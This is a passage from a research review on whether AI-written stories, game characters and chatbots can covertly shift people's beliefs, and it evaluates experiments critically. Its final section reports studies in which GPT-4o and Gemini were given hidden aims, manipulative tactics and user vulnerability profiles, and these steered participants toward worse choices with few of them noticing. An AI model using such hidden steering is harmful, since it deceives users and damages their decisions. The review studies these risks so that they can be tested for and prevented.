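Chu and Liu (2024), in *Can AI tell good stories?*, extended this kind of research to GPT-4, then the most capable model behind ChatGPT. They had ChatGPT write its own versions of stories from published studies, based on descriptions of those stories. More than 2,000 people took part in three preregistered experiments, meaning the plans were recorded beforehand. Chu and Liu varied the label separately from the real author, so some people read a ChatGPT story labeled as human-written and others read a human story labeled as AI-written.

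ChatGPT's stories were often about as persuasive as the human-written ones, and readers generally raised fewer objections to them. According to the paper's abstract, ChatGPT also often matched the human writers on absorption, but Chu and Liu's own article in Down To Earth describes the human stories as generally more absorbing in all three experiments, regardless of how the stories were labelled. The difference in absorption was probably small or uneven.

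Either way, the results fit poorly with the idea that stories persuade by absorbing readers until they stop objecting. ChatGPT's stories were no more absorbing, yet readers objected to them less, and this did not make the stories more persuasive. One possible explanation is that readers find less to object to in smooth, orderly prose. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), Chu says AI's writing is consistent and logical but less engaging than people's. If that is the reason, an innkeeper in a game could make a false claim without the player objecting because he is easy to follow, even without absorbing her in the story.

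The human stories in these experiments came from social science research and public campaigns. Matching them is far from matching a good novelist, but they are the more relevant comparison for studying influence because researchers had used them to change people's minds.

A larger pool of stories gives a better measure of absorption itself. Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, asked 100 German students to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, each on a different subject, such as a creative saleswoman. They had ChatGPT write stories on the same 100 subjects. It then ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4. Another 380 people each read one of the 200 stories without being told anything about AI.

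Readers were slightly more absorbed in the students' stories than in ChatGPT's (4.90 against 4.65 on a seven-point scale). The difference is 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.41, which barely excludes zero. Readers enjoyed both kinds equally and found them equally original and thought-provoking. The study did not measure readers' beliefs afterwards.

Pronouns seem to explain much of the small gap. First-person words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' text and only 0.2% of ChatGPT's, and readers were more absorbed in stories with more personal pronouns. The researchers did not change the pronouns experimentally, so other features of first-person stories could be responsible. If pronouns do matter, a writer could remove the weakness by adding one line to the prompt, and it would hardly apply to games and companion apps, where characters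 say "I" and "you" all the time.

By 2026 a comparison had found the opposite. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had each participant read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. Readers found ChatGPT's stories more absorbing, and Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports an advantage of 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. The published version had a large sample of 1,682 people, but with only three stories from each side, one weak human story could account for much of the difference.

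GPT-3.5 trailed students in 2023, and ChatGPT beat human writers three years later. Models improved in that time, and the 2023 gap should not be taken as a limit on current ones, but the studies also compared them with different human writers, so the change in results doesn't reflect model progress alone. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models*, Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's stories matched or beat highly rated ones from Reddit. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) surveys the conflicting studies and finds that lay readers often like AI writing as much as human writing or more, while experts consistently prefer the human texts.

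*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI excerpts with those of expert human writers. When the models worked from prompts alone, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the writing quality of the human excerpts, with odds of nearly eight to one, while 516 college-educated general readers leaned towards the AI excerpts. A player is more likely to resemble the general readers, so a critic's low opinion of a game character's dialogue would be a poor guide to its effect on the player.

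### What an AI label changes

Telling readers that a machine wrote a story can matter more than whether a machine actually wrote it. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) showed this in *Creative Artificial Intelligence and Narrative Transportation*, using stories written by people. In their first experiment, 325 people read a short scene about a couple who were either parting for the last time or running late for a flight. Beforehand, some read a short description of AI systems that generate stories, and the others read two facts about an invented author named Mika J. Baker.

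The people who thought an AI had written the scene were less absorbed. Appel and colleagues put the label's effect at about 0.45 standard deviations, roughly twice the gap they later found between real ChatGPT stories and students' stories. Readers seem to be less absorbed because they expect a system that has never experienced love or a missed flight to have nothing true to say about either.

In Messingschlager and Appel's second experiment, with 489 people, the label again lowered absorption in stories about everyday life but not in science fiction. Labels could therefore have little effect in a fantasy game, where players don't expect the author to have experienced anything like the events. A later and much larger series of experiments gives this exception less support. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that readers rated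 ChatGPT's stories and poems lower when they thought a machine had written them, and that it made no consistent difference whether the characters were humans, aliens or robots. However, those experiments measured quality, creativity and enjoyment, so the label may still affect absorption differently.

Some studies find little or no penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) randomly labelled two uplifting stories of about 200 words as human, as AI or not at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, had written both. On a seven-point scale, average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and chance could explain the differences. With 254 people in the analysis, the experiment was too small to detect a small penalty. The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the stories.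 They typically estimated that the same text had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labelled as human and 6 minutes when it was labelled as AI.

An AI label may also affect people's behaviour less than their ratings suggest. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and told half of their 654 readers that Brown had written it. They stopped everyone halfway and measured how much money and effort they would spend to read the rest. A summary of the study, *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories*, reports that readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI-written, but spent just as much on it and read for just as long. Game players might likewise complain about AI dialogue but keep talking to the characters.

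An AI label probably weakens a story's influence on belief somewhat, but it is still unclear by how much and for which beliefs. Chu and Liu found that the label consistently reduced readers' absorption and increased their objections. In theory, readers who object more should be persuaded less. But in the same experiments, ChatGPT's stories drew fewer objections without being more persuasive, so a change in objections does not reliably produce a matching change in belief.

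Readers also have to notice the label and remember it. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 43 of 300 people could not correctly recall the author line, although they had seen it a few minutes earlier and nearly all of them had understood the story. In Messingschlager and Appel's first experiment, 71 of 423 people failed to recall the supposed author. Both studies excluded these people from the analysis. That makes sense for testing a theory, but it means the results describe only people who noticed and remembered the label. The average effect on everyone who sees a label is probably smaller.

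People may remember labels poorly outside fiction too. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) found in *Who—or What—Told You?* that people were bad at remembering which content came from an AI and which from a person. A label's protection might therefore wear off, as in the sleeper effect. Researchers could test this by questioning labelled and unlabelled groups again after a few weeks.

These findings affect how to test a system for covert influence. Volunteers who know they are reading AI fiction may be more guarded than users who read the same text without a label, so telling them could make a test underestimate the effect. Tests should use the same labelling that real users see, or be run both with and without the label. Labelling also cannot replace testing, because the label would be the same on the harmless version of the game and the version the remedy seller paid for.

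### Whether readers can recognise AI fiction

Without a label, most readers cannot reliably identify AI fiction. In two further experiments for *Bot or not*, 905 people read one human story and one ChatGPT story and guessed where each came from. Il Foglio reports that they were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other, compared with 50% for random guessing.

If the participants were split about evenly between the two experiments, chance is unlikely to explain a score as far below 50% as 39%. Readers seem to have noticed a difference between the stories but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they assumed that the story they liked better was the human one. With different stories, the same assumption could produce a score well above 50%, which is another reason to be careful with results from a handful of texts.

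In the German study, Appel and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed that a computer had written their story. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.52 for ChatGPT's stories and 4.23 for the students', but the difference was not statistically significant. Heavy chatbot users told the two apart to some degree. Experience with AI also helped in the Villanova experiments, but familiarity with literature did not.

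Readers also struggle to tell AI stories from those of famous authors, at least in very short pieces. In 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, some by AI and some by himself and other established writers, including Robin Hobb. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that his visitors could not reliably tell which were which and preferred the AI stories, though this was an informal quiz among people who chose to take it. Detection software does not always resolve doubts about who wrote a story. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that online readers accused three of the five winners of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. A detection tool also flagged the three, but a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive.

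People are somewhat better at recognizing AI authorship in other kinds of text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants judged whether a person or a language model had written a justification for a choice, and were right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. Fiction may be harder because readers can mistake an odd phrase or an implausible detail for style.

### What short texts leave out

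Nearly all of these AI stories take a few minutes to read. Lawrence (2025) expects that human authors would win every time if readers compared 20,000-word novellas, but he could not find the readers or writers to test this. His guess is about quality, and length could affect influence differently. A longer story could influence readers less because it gives the model more room for dull or inconsistent passages, or more because it gives the model more chances to repeat a claim.

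Another limitation is that several of the studies measured enjoyment, quality or absorption, but not readers' beliefs about the world outside the story. People can enjoy a story and reject its message, and the readers in Cologne picked up false facts from remarks that had little to do with how good the story was. When readers prefer a model's stories in a blind comparison, this shows that people will read them, which is necessary for the stories to influence beliefs but isn't evidence that they do.

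The most useful next experiment would repeat the Cologne design with AI-written stories. Researchers could plant true and false claims in many different stories, label only some of the stories as AI-written, and question the same readers immediately and a month later. Reminding some readers where the claims came from would show whether any growth in the stories' influence depends on forgetting the source, and whether a label still protects readers after a month.

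## Experiments with interactive fiction, role-play and games

Someone who helps write a story, or plays a part in one, can make the case for a belief as well as read it. The largest experiments on this with AI fiction used the As-If Machine, Ashkinaze and colleagues' co-writing system. Most of the other evidence comes from argumentative writing, older role-play studies and small trials of games.

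### Co-writing a story about one's own life

The As-If Machine uses four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Before writing, a participant fills in a form about their circumstances. The Initializer writes an opening in which an event affects that person's life, the Predictor predicts what would happen to them next, and the Storyteller combines these into a plot. The Autocompleter then suggests a few words whenever the participant pauses mid-sentence. The participant sees the opening and the suggestions, but not the plot that guides the suggestions.

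In early trials, users objected when the system told them how they felt, so the developers instructed the Autocompleter to leave thoughts and emotions to the writer. In the finished stories, the model mostly described settings and physical details, while people expressed worry and used the word "I".

The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding. One group spent about six minutes using software to co-write a story in which their own appointment with a specialist was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, with 894 people, one group wrote about a day when a cyberattack disabled satellites. Each experiment also had two control groups. One read an expert's story on the topic, about a girl cured of cancer in the first experiment and a satellite attack in the second. The other used the same software to write about meeting a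 celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

The expert's story controls for the possibility that co-writers shifted only because they had just spent time on the subject or guessed what the researchers wanted. The unrelated writing controls for effects of co-writing that don't depend on the topic, such as putting people in a good mood. If the co-writers differed from only one control group, one of these explanations would remain open.

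The table gives the co-writers' advantage over each control group, in standard deviations. "Closeness" is how relevant the risk felt to the person's own life and how imaginable it felt.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness | Unrelated co-writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
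| Policy attitudes | Unrelated co-writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Closeness to the issue rose by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more in the satellite experiment. Subtracting one row from another shows that, in the science experiment, the expert's story alone made the issue feel about 0.44 standard deviations closer than unrelated writing about a celebrity did, but it didn't increase support for science funding.

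Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes to science funding were harder to change because people had already formed them. The news had covered science funding about 30 times as much as satellite security over the previous two years, and political ideology predicted people's views on science funding better than their views on satellite security. In the science experiment, co-writing raised support among people who knew little about the topic by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story and 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. The effect on everyone else was close to zero. If this carries over to games, an innkeeper character would have more influence on a player's view of a remedy she had never heard of than on her view of vaccines.

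The survey questions may also explain part of the gap. The science experiment measured attitudes with two items, one of which asked what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. Few people know the current share, so their answers probably varied widely for reasons unrelated to the story, and such variation shrinks an effect measured in standard deviations. The satellite experiment used seven sliders on importance, spending and willingness to vote against cuts. The researchers checked several other explanations for the gap and found little support for them, but they did not repeat the science experiment with the better questions.

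### Closeness or absorption

The researchers also tested whether the As-If Machine changed attitudes by making the issue feel close or by absorbing people in the story. They used mediation analysis, which estimates each step in a chain of effects and multiplies the estimates. In the pooled data from both experiments, co-writing raised closeness by 0.37 standard deviations compared with the expert's story. People one standard deviation higher in closeness were 0.42 higher in support, other things being equal. The effect through closeness alone was therefore 0.37 × 0.42, or about 0.15. The effect through closeness and then absorption was 0.05, and they found no effect through absorption alone.

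This is further evidence against the theory that stories persuade by absorbing people, but it is weak evidence about cause. The researchers randomly assigned people to write or read, but could not randomly assign how close they felt to the issue. People who already support science funding may find it easier to imagine losing out from cuts. The size of the estimated effect gives some reason to suspect a problem of this sort. In the comparison with unrelated writing, the analysis estimates that closeness raised support for science funding by 0.33 standard deviations, although support rose by only 0.10 in total. Either something else about the writing lowered support by 0.23, or closeness and support were partly linked for other reasons.

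Participants accepted 4,068 of the 23,496 suggestions, and those who accepted more text shifted their views no further than those who accepted less. That fits the idea that people persuade themselves while writing, but the suggestions they read and rejected, or the opening that the system chose for them, could also have influenced them. The researchers tested the system as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of the opening, the personal details and the suggestions.

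Realism also limited what the system could do. Some people found the 14-month wait absurd, and one suggestion was for a participant to phone an aunt who had died. Others became so caught up in their predicament that they stopped thinking about policy. Having a low opinion of AI did not detectably reduce the stories' effect.

None of this influence was covert, since participants knew the general topic in advance. The researchers acknowledge that someone else could run the system without telling users. They measured attitudes immediately after the writing, so the experiments do not show whether the shifts lasted a week.

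### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues studied hidden slant in writing suggestions by asking 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with a slanted assistant argued for its side more often, and their answers to a later survey also tended to favour that side.

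Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this in 2026 with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, who wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice that its suggestions were biased. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

People in that study shifted their views more when a model suggested arguments as possible continuations of their own sentences than when they read similar suggestions as ordinary text. This comparison is directly relevant to interactive fiction. It also resembles the old finding that speakers persuade themselves more than they persuade listeners, although here the model had come up with the arguments.

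Both studies used opinion pieces, in which people write as themselves. A novelist using the same assistant could give the suggested opinion to a villain without endorsing it. Games are closer to these studies than novels are, because many let the player choose from a few ready-made replies. If all three replies to an innkeeper assumed that healers are greedy, the player would have to express that view to continue the conversation. Nobody seems to have tested whether this shifts players' beliefs, though the experiment would be simple.

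### Playing a part

Janis and King's evidence for self-persuasion came from short talks that students gave in a laboratory, so it matters whether later studies found a similar effect in more realistic settings.

Janis did so himself in 1965, with Leon Mann. They asked young women who smoked to act out a visit to a docter who tells them they have lung cancer. A comparison group listened to a recording of one of these sessions. Two weeks later, the women who had played the patient said they were smoking about ten fewer cigarettes a day, and the listeners about five fewer. Some difference remained after 18 months. Only 26 women took part, and they reported their own smoking. Still, it is one of the few role-play experiments in which everyone knew the scene was invented and the researchers followed what people did afterwards in their own lives.

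A larger test came from debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign teams to sides. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele reported in 2022 that debaters' beliefs about relevant facts moved towards the side they had to argue, as did their choices about which charities should receive money. This shift happened even though debaters, like actors, have a good excuse for what they say, and their audience knows that they may not mean it.

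In a 2024 replication led by David Vaidis across 39 laboratories, nearly 4,900 people wrote either an essay against their own view or a neutral one. Some of those arguing against their own view were reminded that they were free to refuse, and others were simply told to write. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their views more, because they have less of an excuse for what they wrote. The study found no difference between these two groups, but people who argued against their own view did move towards the essay's position compared with those who wrote a neutral essay. This counts against dissonance as the explanation, which should not apply in fiction, and leaves the search for arguments as a good candidate for explaining how role-play changes beliefs.

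Avatars also have a reasonably consistent effect on the people who use them. Rabindra Ratan and colleagues pooled 46 experiments on this "Proteus effect" in 2020 and found correlations between 0.22 and 0.26, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation. Much of this research measures behaviour during or soon after a virtual session, such as how close people stand to someone else. It gives little reason to expect that playing a character in a text game, without a visible avatar, will change a player's beliefs a month later.

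The evidence on role-play with a language model is much weaker. Yuan and colleagues assigned 100 people to spend a fictional day in one of four jobs, such as janitor or firefighter. GPT-4o described a series of situations, and participants could choose one of its suggested decisions or type their own. The model also included scenes from home life, such as a police officer forgetting a relative's birthday, and ended with questions about how society treats such workers.

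Players reported understanding the job better afterwards, and many described strong empathy. But everyone played, so the study had no comparison group, and the game made its purpose obvious by ending with a question about how employers could better support caregivers. The four groups could have served as controls for each other if the study had asked all of them about all four jobs. If janitor players had warmed to janitors more than firefighter players did, the story would be the likely cause.

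The researchers had asked the model to include the prejudice that workers in these jobs face, so that players could reflect on it, but some players said in interviews that the model had reinforced stereotypes about the jobs. A model that invents scenes during play may depict a prejudice convincingly without doing much to challenge it, and the designers cannot check every scene in advance.

### Games with a message

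Two trials put an AI character in a game about the environment. In *Eternagram*, the player meets Ryno, a stranger with amnesia, on an imitation of Instagram. Ryno, played by GPT-4, turns out to be an AI from a planet ruined by climate disaster. Zhou, Hendra and colleagues (2024) designed the game mainly to measure attitudes to climate change. They surveyed 33 people in China three weeks before they played and again afterwards. During the game, Ryno also asked the players climate questions adapted to his world.

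Players' answers to Ryno were correlated with their later survey answers (0.39) but not significantly with their earlier ones (0.28). Zhou and colleagues interpret this as assimilation, in which players' attitudes moved towards those they had expressed in the game. The evidence doesn't support this interpretation. With 33 players, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance, even though only one is statistically significant. Players also gave their in-game and final answers close together, three weeks after the first survey, and answers given close together tend to agree. The study had no control group, and the researchers themselves describe the players' attitudes as basically stable.

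They hid the climate theme at the start, partly because open climate messages can alienate people who oppose climate action. For later versions, they suggest that ChatGPT could assess what players say and choose its information accordingly, for example by showing more environmental problems to players who are content with how things are. Their cause is public-spirited, but the remedy seller's innkeeper would use the same method.

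In *EcoEcho*, AI characters talk players into actions, and the game then shows the environmental consequences. *Can AI Prompt Humans?* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested the game on 23 people. After playing, the players intended to behave more sustainably, but their attitudes changed only marginally. Intentions are easy to express just after a game about sustainability, and a sample this small shows little more than that the idea deserves a proper trial.

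The conventional game *Spent* shows that a message can also have the opposite of its intended effect. Players try to get through a month on very little money, and the designers wanted this to create sympathy for poor people. Gina Roussos and John Dovidio found in 2016 that playing it did not improve attitudes towards the poor overall and made some players less sympathetic. They suggested that this was because players control what happens in the game. A player who survives the month by choosing well may conclude that poor people could do the same. Ian Bogost described how games persuade through their rules, but in *Spent* the rules conveyed a message the designers did not intend, and reading the script would not reveal it.

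### Games that teach resistance

In *Bad News*, released in 2018, the player becomes a publisher of fake news who gains followers by stirring up anger and impersonating experts. The game is meant to help people recognise these tricks later. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden found that players rated misleading posts as less reliable after the game than before, and later experiments found the same effect when comparing players with people who had played *Tetris* instead. So playing a manipulator can teach people how manipulation works without making them sympathetic to it.

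The main criticism is that players may come to trust everything less. Devasia and colleagues cite this as a reason for designing their own misinformation games differently. For example, a player might see ten true and ten false headlines. Before the game, she calls six of the false ones and three of the true ones fake. Afterwards, she calls eight of the false ones and five of the true ones fake. She catches more false headlines because she has become more suspicious overall, but she is no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

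Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed data from earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game to separate better judgement from greater suspicion. They found that the games mostly made players more suspicious. Players were no better at distinguishing true from false when the items were comparable. Later work by Johannes Leder, Roozenbeek and others found that adding exercises with feedback did improve players' judgement, so the weakness may come from the lack of such exercises rather than from the game format.

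LLMimic, from *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to AI persuasion. One group played the role of a language model in training. They guessed the next word, copied example answers and chose the replies that would earn a higher reward, including persuasive messages about losing weight. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots, which asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or recommended hotels while favouring certain ones.

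Playing LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, but the share of people persuaded fell by less than that. If a chatbot persuaded half of the control group, for example, the same odds ratio would mean that it persuaded about 37% of those who had played. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. Also, no real money changed hands.

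It is also unclear why the tutorial reduced persuasion. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the control group rated theirs, but these ratings did not predict whether a chatbot persuaded them. The tutorial differed from the video in content as well as in being a game, so the experiment can't show that role-play was what helped. Persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including the appeal for charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build a general resistance to good causes as well as bad ones. A player trained this way might dismiss the health charity's innkeeper as well as the remedy seller's.

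### The long dispute over violent games

Researchers can disagree about a small effect for years, as they have about violent video games. A 2010 meta-analysis by Craig Anderson and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.2 between violent games and aggressive behaviour, and they considered the matter settled. Joseph Hilgard and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2017 and concluded that studies with positive results had been more likely to be published, and that the short-term effects in experiments were much smaller than originally estimated.

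The way researchers measured aggression made the dispute worse. Many laboratories used the loudness or length of a noise blast that people gave to an opponent, who was often fictitious. Malte Elson counted 157 ways of scoring this task in 130 publications. With so many to choose from, a researcher can find an effect in random data without meaning to cheat. Giving someone a noise blast is also very different from fighting at school.

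Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between playing violent games and aggression in a 2019 study of about 1,000 British teenagers. They committed to their analysis in advance, used official ratings of how violent the games were, and asked parents about the teenagers' aggression. Reviews of studies that follow children over time still tend to find a small link, and researchers disagree on whether it matters.

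Studies of AI fiction could easily repeat this history. Like the noise blast, attitudes to an invented guild would be easy to shift but only loosely connected to real decisions, such as whether someone sees a doctor. Before collecting any data, researchers should choose one main outcome, as close as is safe to the belief or action that worries them, and decide the smallest effect that would matter. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations would be trivial in one player but might matter in a game with 50 million players.

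### Characters run by language models

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned players to a slanted or neutral version of a language-model character in a game and measured whether the character changed their beliefs about the real world. The trials of *Eternagram* and *EcoEcho* come closest among games. Researchers have also tried talking AI characters in environmental education, but those characters teach openly and are not part of a game that people play for its own sake.

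The most systematic overview is *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026), which screened 377 records from 2022 to early 2026 and analysed 42 papers. Its ten research questions cover topics such as how lifelike the characters are, how fast they reply and how designers control them, but none concerns players' beliefs. The safety problems it counts include invented facts, bias, toxic language and loss of privacy, with no category for influence on the player. Some of the 42 papers may have asked about beliefs in passing, but beliefs are unlikely to have been the main topic of any of them.

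The research is also badly suited to finding small effects. User studies typically had 25 to 30 participants, and 16 of the 42 papers did not compare their system with anything. An experiment with two groups of 15 can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, which is larger than almost any effect of fiction on belief reported so far.

Only 13 of the systems had long-term memory, and Mian and colleagues found none that adapted a character's personality to a player from one session to the next. Research prototypes therefore differ from a game in which an innkeeper remembers that the player's mother is in hospital. Only two papers described systems with safeguards that operate while the game is running. In one project, the developers found that their short personality prompts did not cover every situation, and GPT filled the gaps with violence they had not wanted.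 A slanted view of doctors could enter a game in the same way.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is one randomised experiment that compares AI characters with scripted ones. In it, 130 young people played a first-year student organising a campus festival. Half could type anything to characters driven by GPT-4.1-mini, while the others chose from fixed replies. Typing freely gave players more sense of control but took more mental effort, and it did not significantly improve the game. Players who typed freely also trusted the characters less.

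This could make players easier or harder to influence. A player who is working hard to phrase her next question may have less attention left for objections, or she may take in less of the answer. The lower trust doesn't rule out influence, because the trust questions covered only whether characters understood the player and replied usefully, and a clumsy character can still plant a belief. Players thought free conversation suited investigation and negotiation less well than casual chat and relationship-building, which would include an innkeeper's nightly gossip.

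The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could build one small fantasy game and randomly assign players to four versions of its innkeeper:

- a language-model character who works a claim about health into his conversation
- the same character, with the same model and memory, who talks about dragons instead
- a scripted character who makes the health claim in fixed lines
- the dragon character, followed by a one-page leaflet that makes the health claim openly

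Comparing the two language-model characters would measure the effect of the slant. The scripted character would show whether responding to the player has an effect beyond that of the words themselves, but only if players can type freely to him too. Otherwise, as in the festival experiment, the comparison could not separate the effect of typing from that of talking to a model. The leaflet would show whether the fiction has an effect beyond that of a plain statement.

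Each group would need about 400 players, or 1,600 in total, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five. That is fewer than Chu and Liu recruited to read stories. The claim would have to be harmless and new to most people, such as one about which herbal tea helps with sleep. Different players should hear different claims from different characters, so that the result doesn't depend on one good anecdote. Players should answer questions out of character weeks before the game, right after it and a month later, with the key question hidden among unrelated ones. They could also choose a free box of tea, which would test whether the innkeeper had affected what they do as well as what they believe.

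A language model will not present the claim identically to every player. Some players will keep talking to the innkeeper and hear it ten times, while others will take their quest and leave. The main analysis should compare everyone assigned to the slanted innkeeper with everyone assigned to the dragon version, including those who barely spoke to him. Comparing players by how often they heard the claim would be a mistake, because those who ask for more health advice probably differ in other ways. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell players about the slant and correct the claim, and a final survey could check whether the correction worked.

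## Experiments with chatbots that pursue a hidden aim

The most direct tests of covert steering use ordinary chat, in which the chatbot gives advice as an assistant and people have every reason to take what it writes as sincere. These experiments involve no story, character or game, so applying their results to a game character such as an innkeeper takes some guesswork.

### Advice with a hidden incentive

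Shen and colleagues had each participant pick an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether mental health apps help. The participant rated a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated the statement again.

The experiment had six conditions. The model had a hidden harmful incentive in two, a hidden prosocial incentive in two, and no incentive in the other two. One harmful incentive was to steer people towards spending, and its prosocial counterpart was to point out cheaper alternatives. In one condition of each pair, the model also saw a profile of the user, with details such as personality, values and income.

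The table gives the average shift in points. For the harmful and prosocial incentives, a positive number means people moved in the direction the chatbot was steering them.

| Hidden incentive | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.70 | 10.38 |
| Prosocial | −2.77 | −0.36 |
| None | 3.45 | −0.50 |

Chatbots with harmful incentives moved people by about 10 points, while those with prosocial incentives had no detectable effect in the intended direction. Seeing a profile made no clear difference.

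The headline result is a shift of 5.83 points with a hidden incentive, against 1.44 without one. With groups of similar size, however, these figures average about 4.2 points across the four incentive conditions. Reversing the sign of the prosocial results gives 5.83, so the published figure seems to count any rise in the ratings, including rises that went against the prosocial chatbots' aim. When only movement in the intended direction is counted, the advantage over no incentive shrinks from 4.4 points to about 2.8, which is close to what chance could produce. The difference between harmful and prosocial incentives is the firmer result.

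Shen and colleagues suggest that harmful incentives had more room to change beliefs, because people may resist a harmful belief at first, while many already hold the prosocial view. The wording of the statements makes this plausible for some topics. For example, a person who rates "Overworking can improve life outcomes" at 15 out of 100 can go up by 85 points but down by only 15, so a chatbot that urges rest could hardly have a measurable effect. The explanation fits other topics less well. Most participants used AI often, and many presumably already agreed that AI tools can help people learn, which left little room for a chatbot promoting that view to change their beliefs.

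The prosocial chatbots also pushed users less. The harmful version steered people towards a worldview, while the prosocial version presented several perspectives. A balanced answer shouldn't change the average rating much, even when there is plenty of room for it to move. Some prosocial chatbots may even have worked against their aim. A chatbot that kindly tells a lonely user to call a friend also shows that AI can provide emotional support, which is the statement that user had to rate.

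The conditions without an incentive support the same conclusion. Without a profile, people who got plain advice moved 3.45 points towards the statement, and people who talked to a prosocial chatbot moved 2.77 points towards it, so the prosocial incentive seems to have had no effect rather than backfired. Compared with plain advice, the harmful incentive added about 6 points without a profile and about 11 with one. With about 170 people in each group, chance could easily explain this apparent advantage for personalisation.

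A reanalysis could test whether room to move on the rating scale explains the result by comparing people who gave the same first rating, say close to 50. If it does, harmful and prosocial incentives should shift these people about equally. A new experiment could reverse half the statements. If the gap disappeared, harmful aims would not be more persuasive in themselves, and a charity could use the same methods to move people just as far on beliefs they don't yet hold.

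### Choosing the worse option

A person can agree with a general statement without going on to make a bad decision. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people choose between options for someone with a set problem, either a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or an emotional difficulty, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three bad ones. One of the bad trackers, for example, cost little at first but needed a subscription that eventually exceeded the budget.

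People rated the options, discussed them for about ten turns with one of three versions of GPT-4o, and then rated them again. The neutral version tried to help. The second version had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the person to one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of 11 tactics, such as guilt and false urgency.

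| Choices that got worse | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

These effects look much larger than the shifts in Shen and colleagues' experiment, partly because the manipulative versions were compared with a neutral version that improved many choices. The neutral version moved people to the best option in 31.7% of purchases, against about 5% for the manipulative versions. The gap therefore doesn't measure how people chose with a manipulative chatbot compared with no chatbot. Another reason is that a switch from one bad option to another counted as a worse choice.

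The choices were hypothetical too. People had no earlier opinion of an unbranded fitness tracker, and they would never have to pay for it. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger shifts on an unfamiliar topic in their co-writing experiments. People's decisions about their own money or mother could be much harder to influence.

Giving the chatbot a list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people's choices got worse, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough. But the version without the list was also given the person's personality scores and instructed to consider their vulnerabilities before each reply. Even so, a remedy seller could probably give the innkeeper a goal without listing tactics.

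Few people complained, and at least three quarters of those who talked to a manipulative version called it helpful. In open-ended comments on the purchases, 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the model had only the goal, and 28.9% did so when it also had the tactics. For emotional problems, both figures were below 10%. The researchers did not ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious without saying so.

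### Manipulative moves and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues measured decisions that seemed to involve real money. Their nine studies, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an initial opinion, then either talked with the model for at least five turns or, as a control, flipped over cards that presented only one side. On a policy question, all six cards argued either for the policy or against it.

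The model received one of two instructions for pursuing its covert goal. The explicit steering instruction was to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. The non-explicit steering instruction was simply to pursue the goal without deceiving people or inventing misinformation. An ordinary business that wanted more sales might write an instruction much like the non-explicit one.

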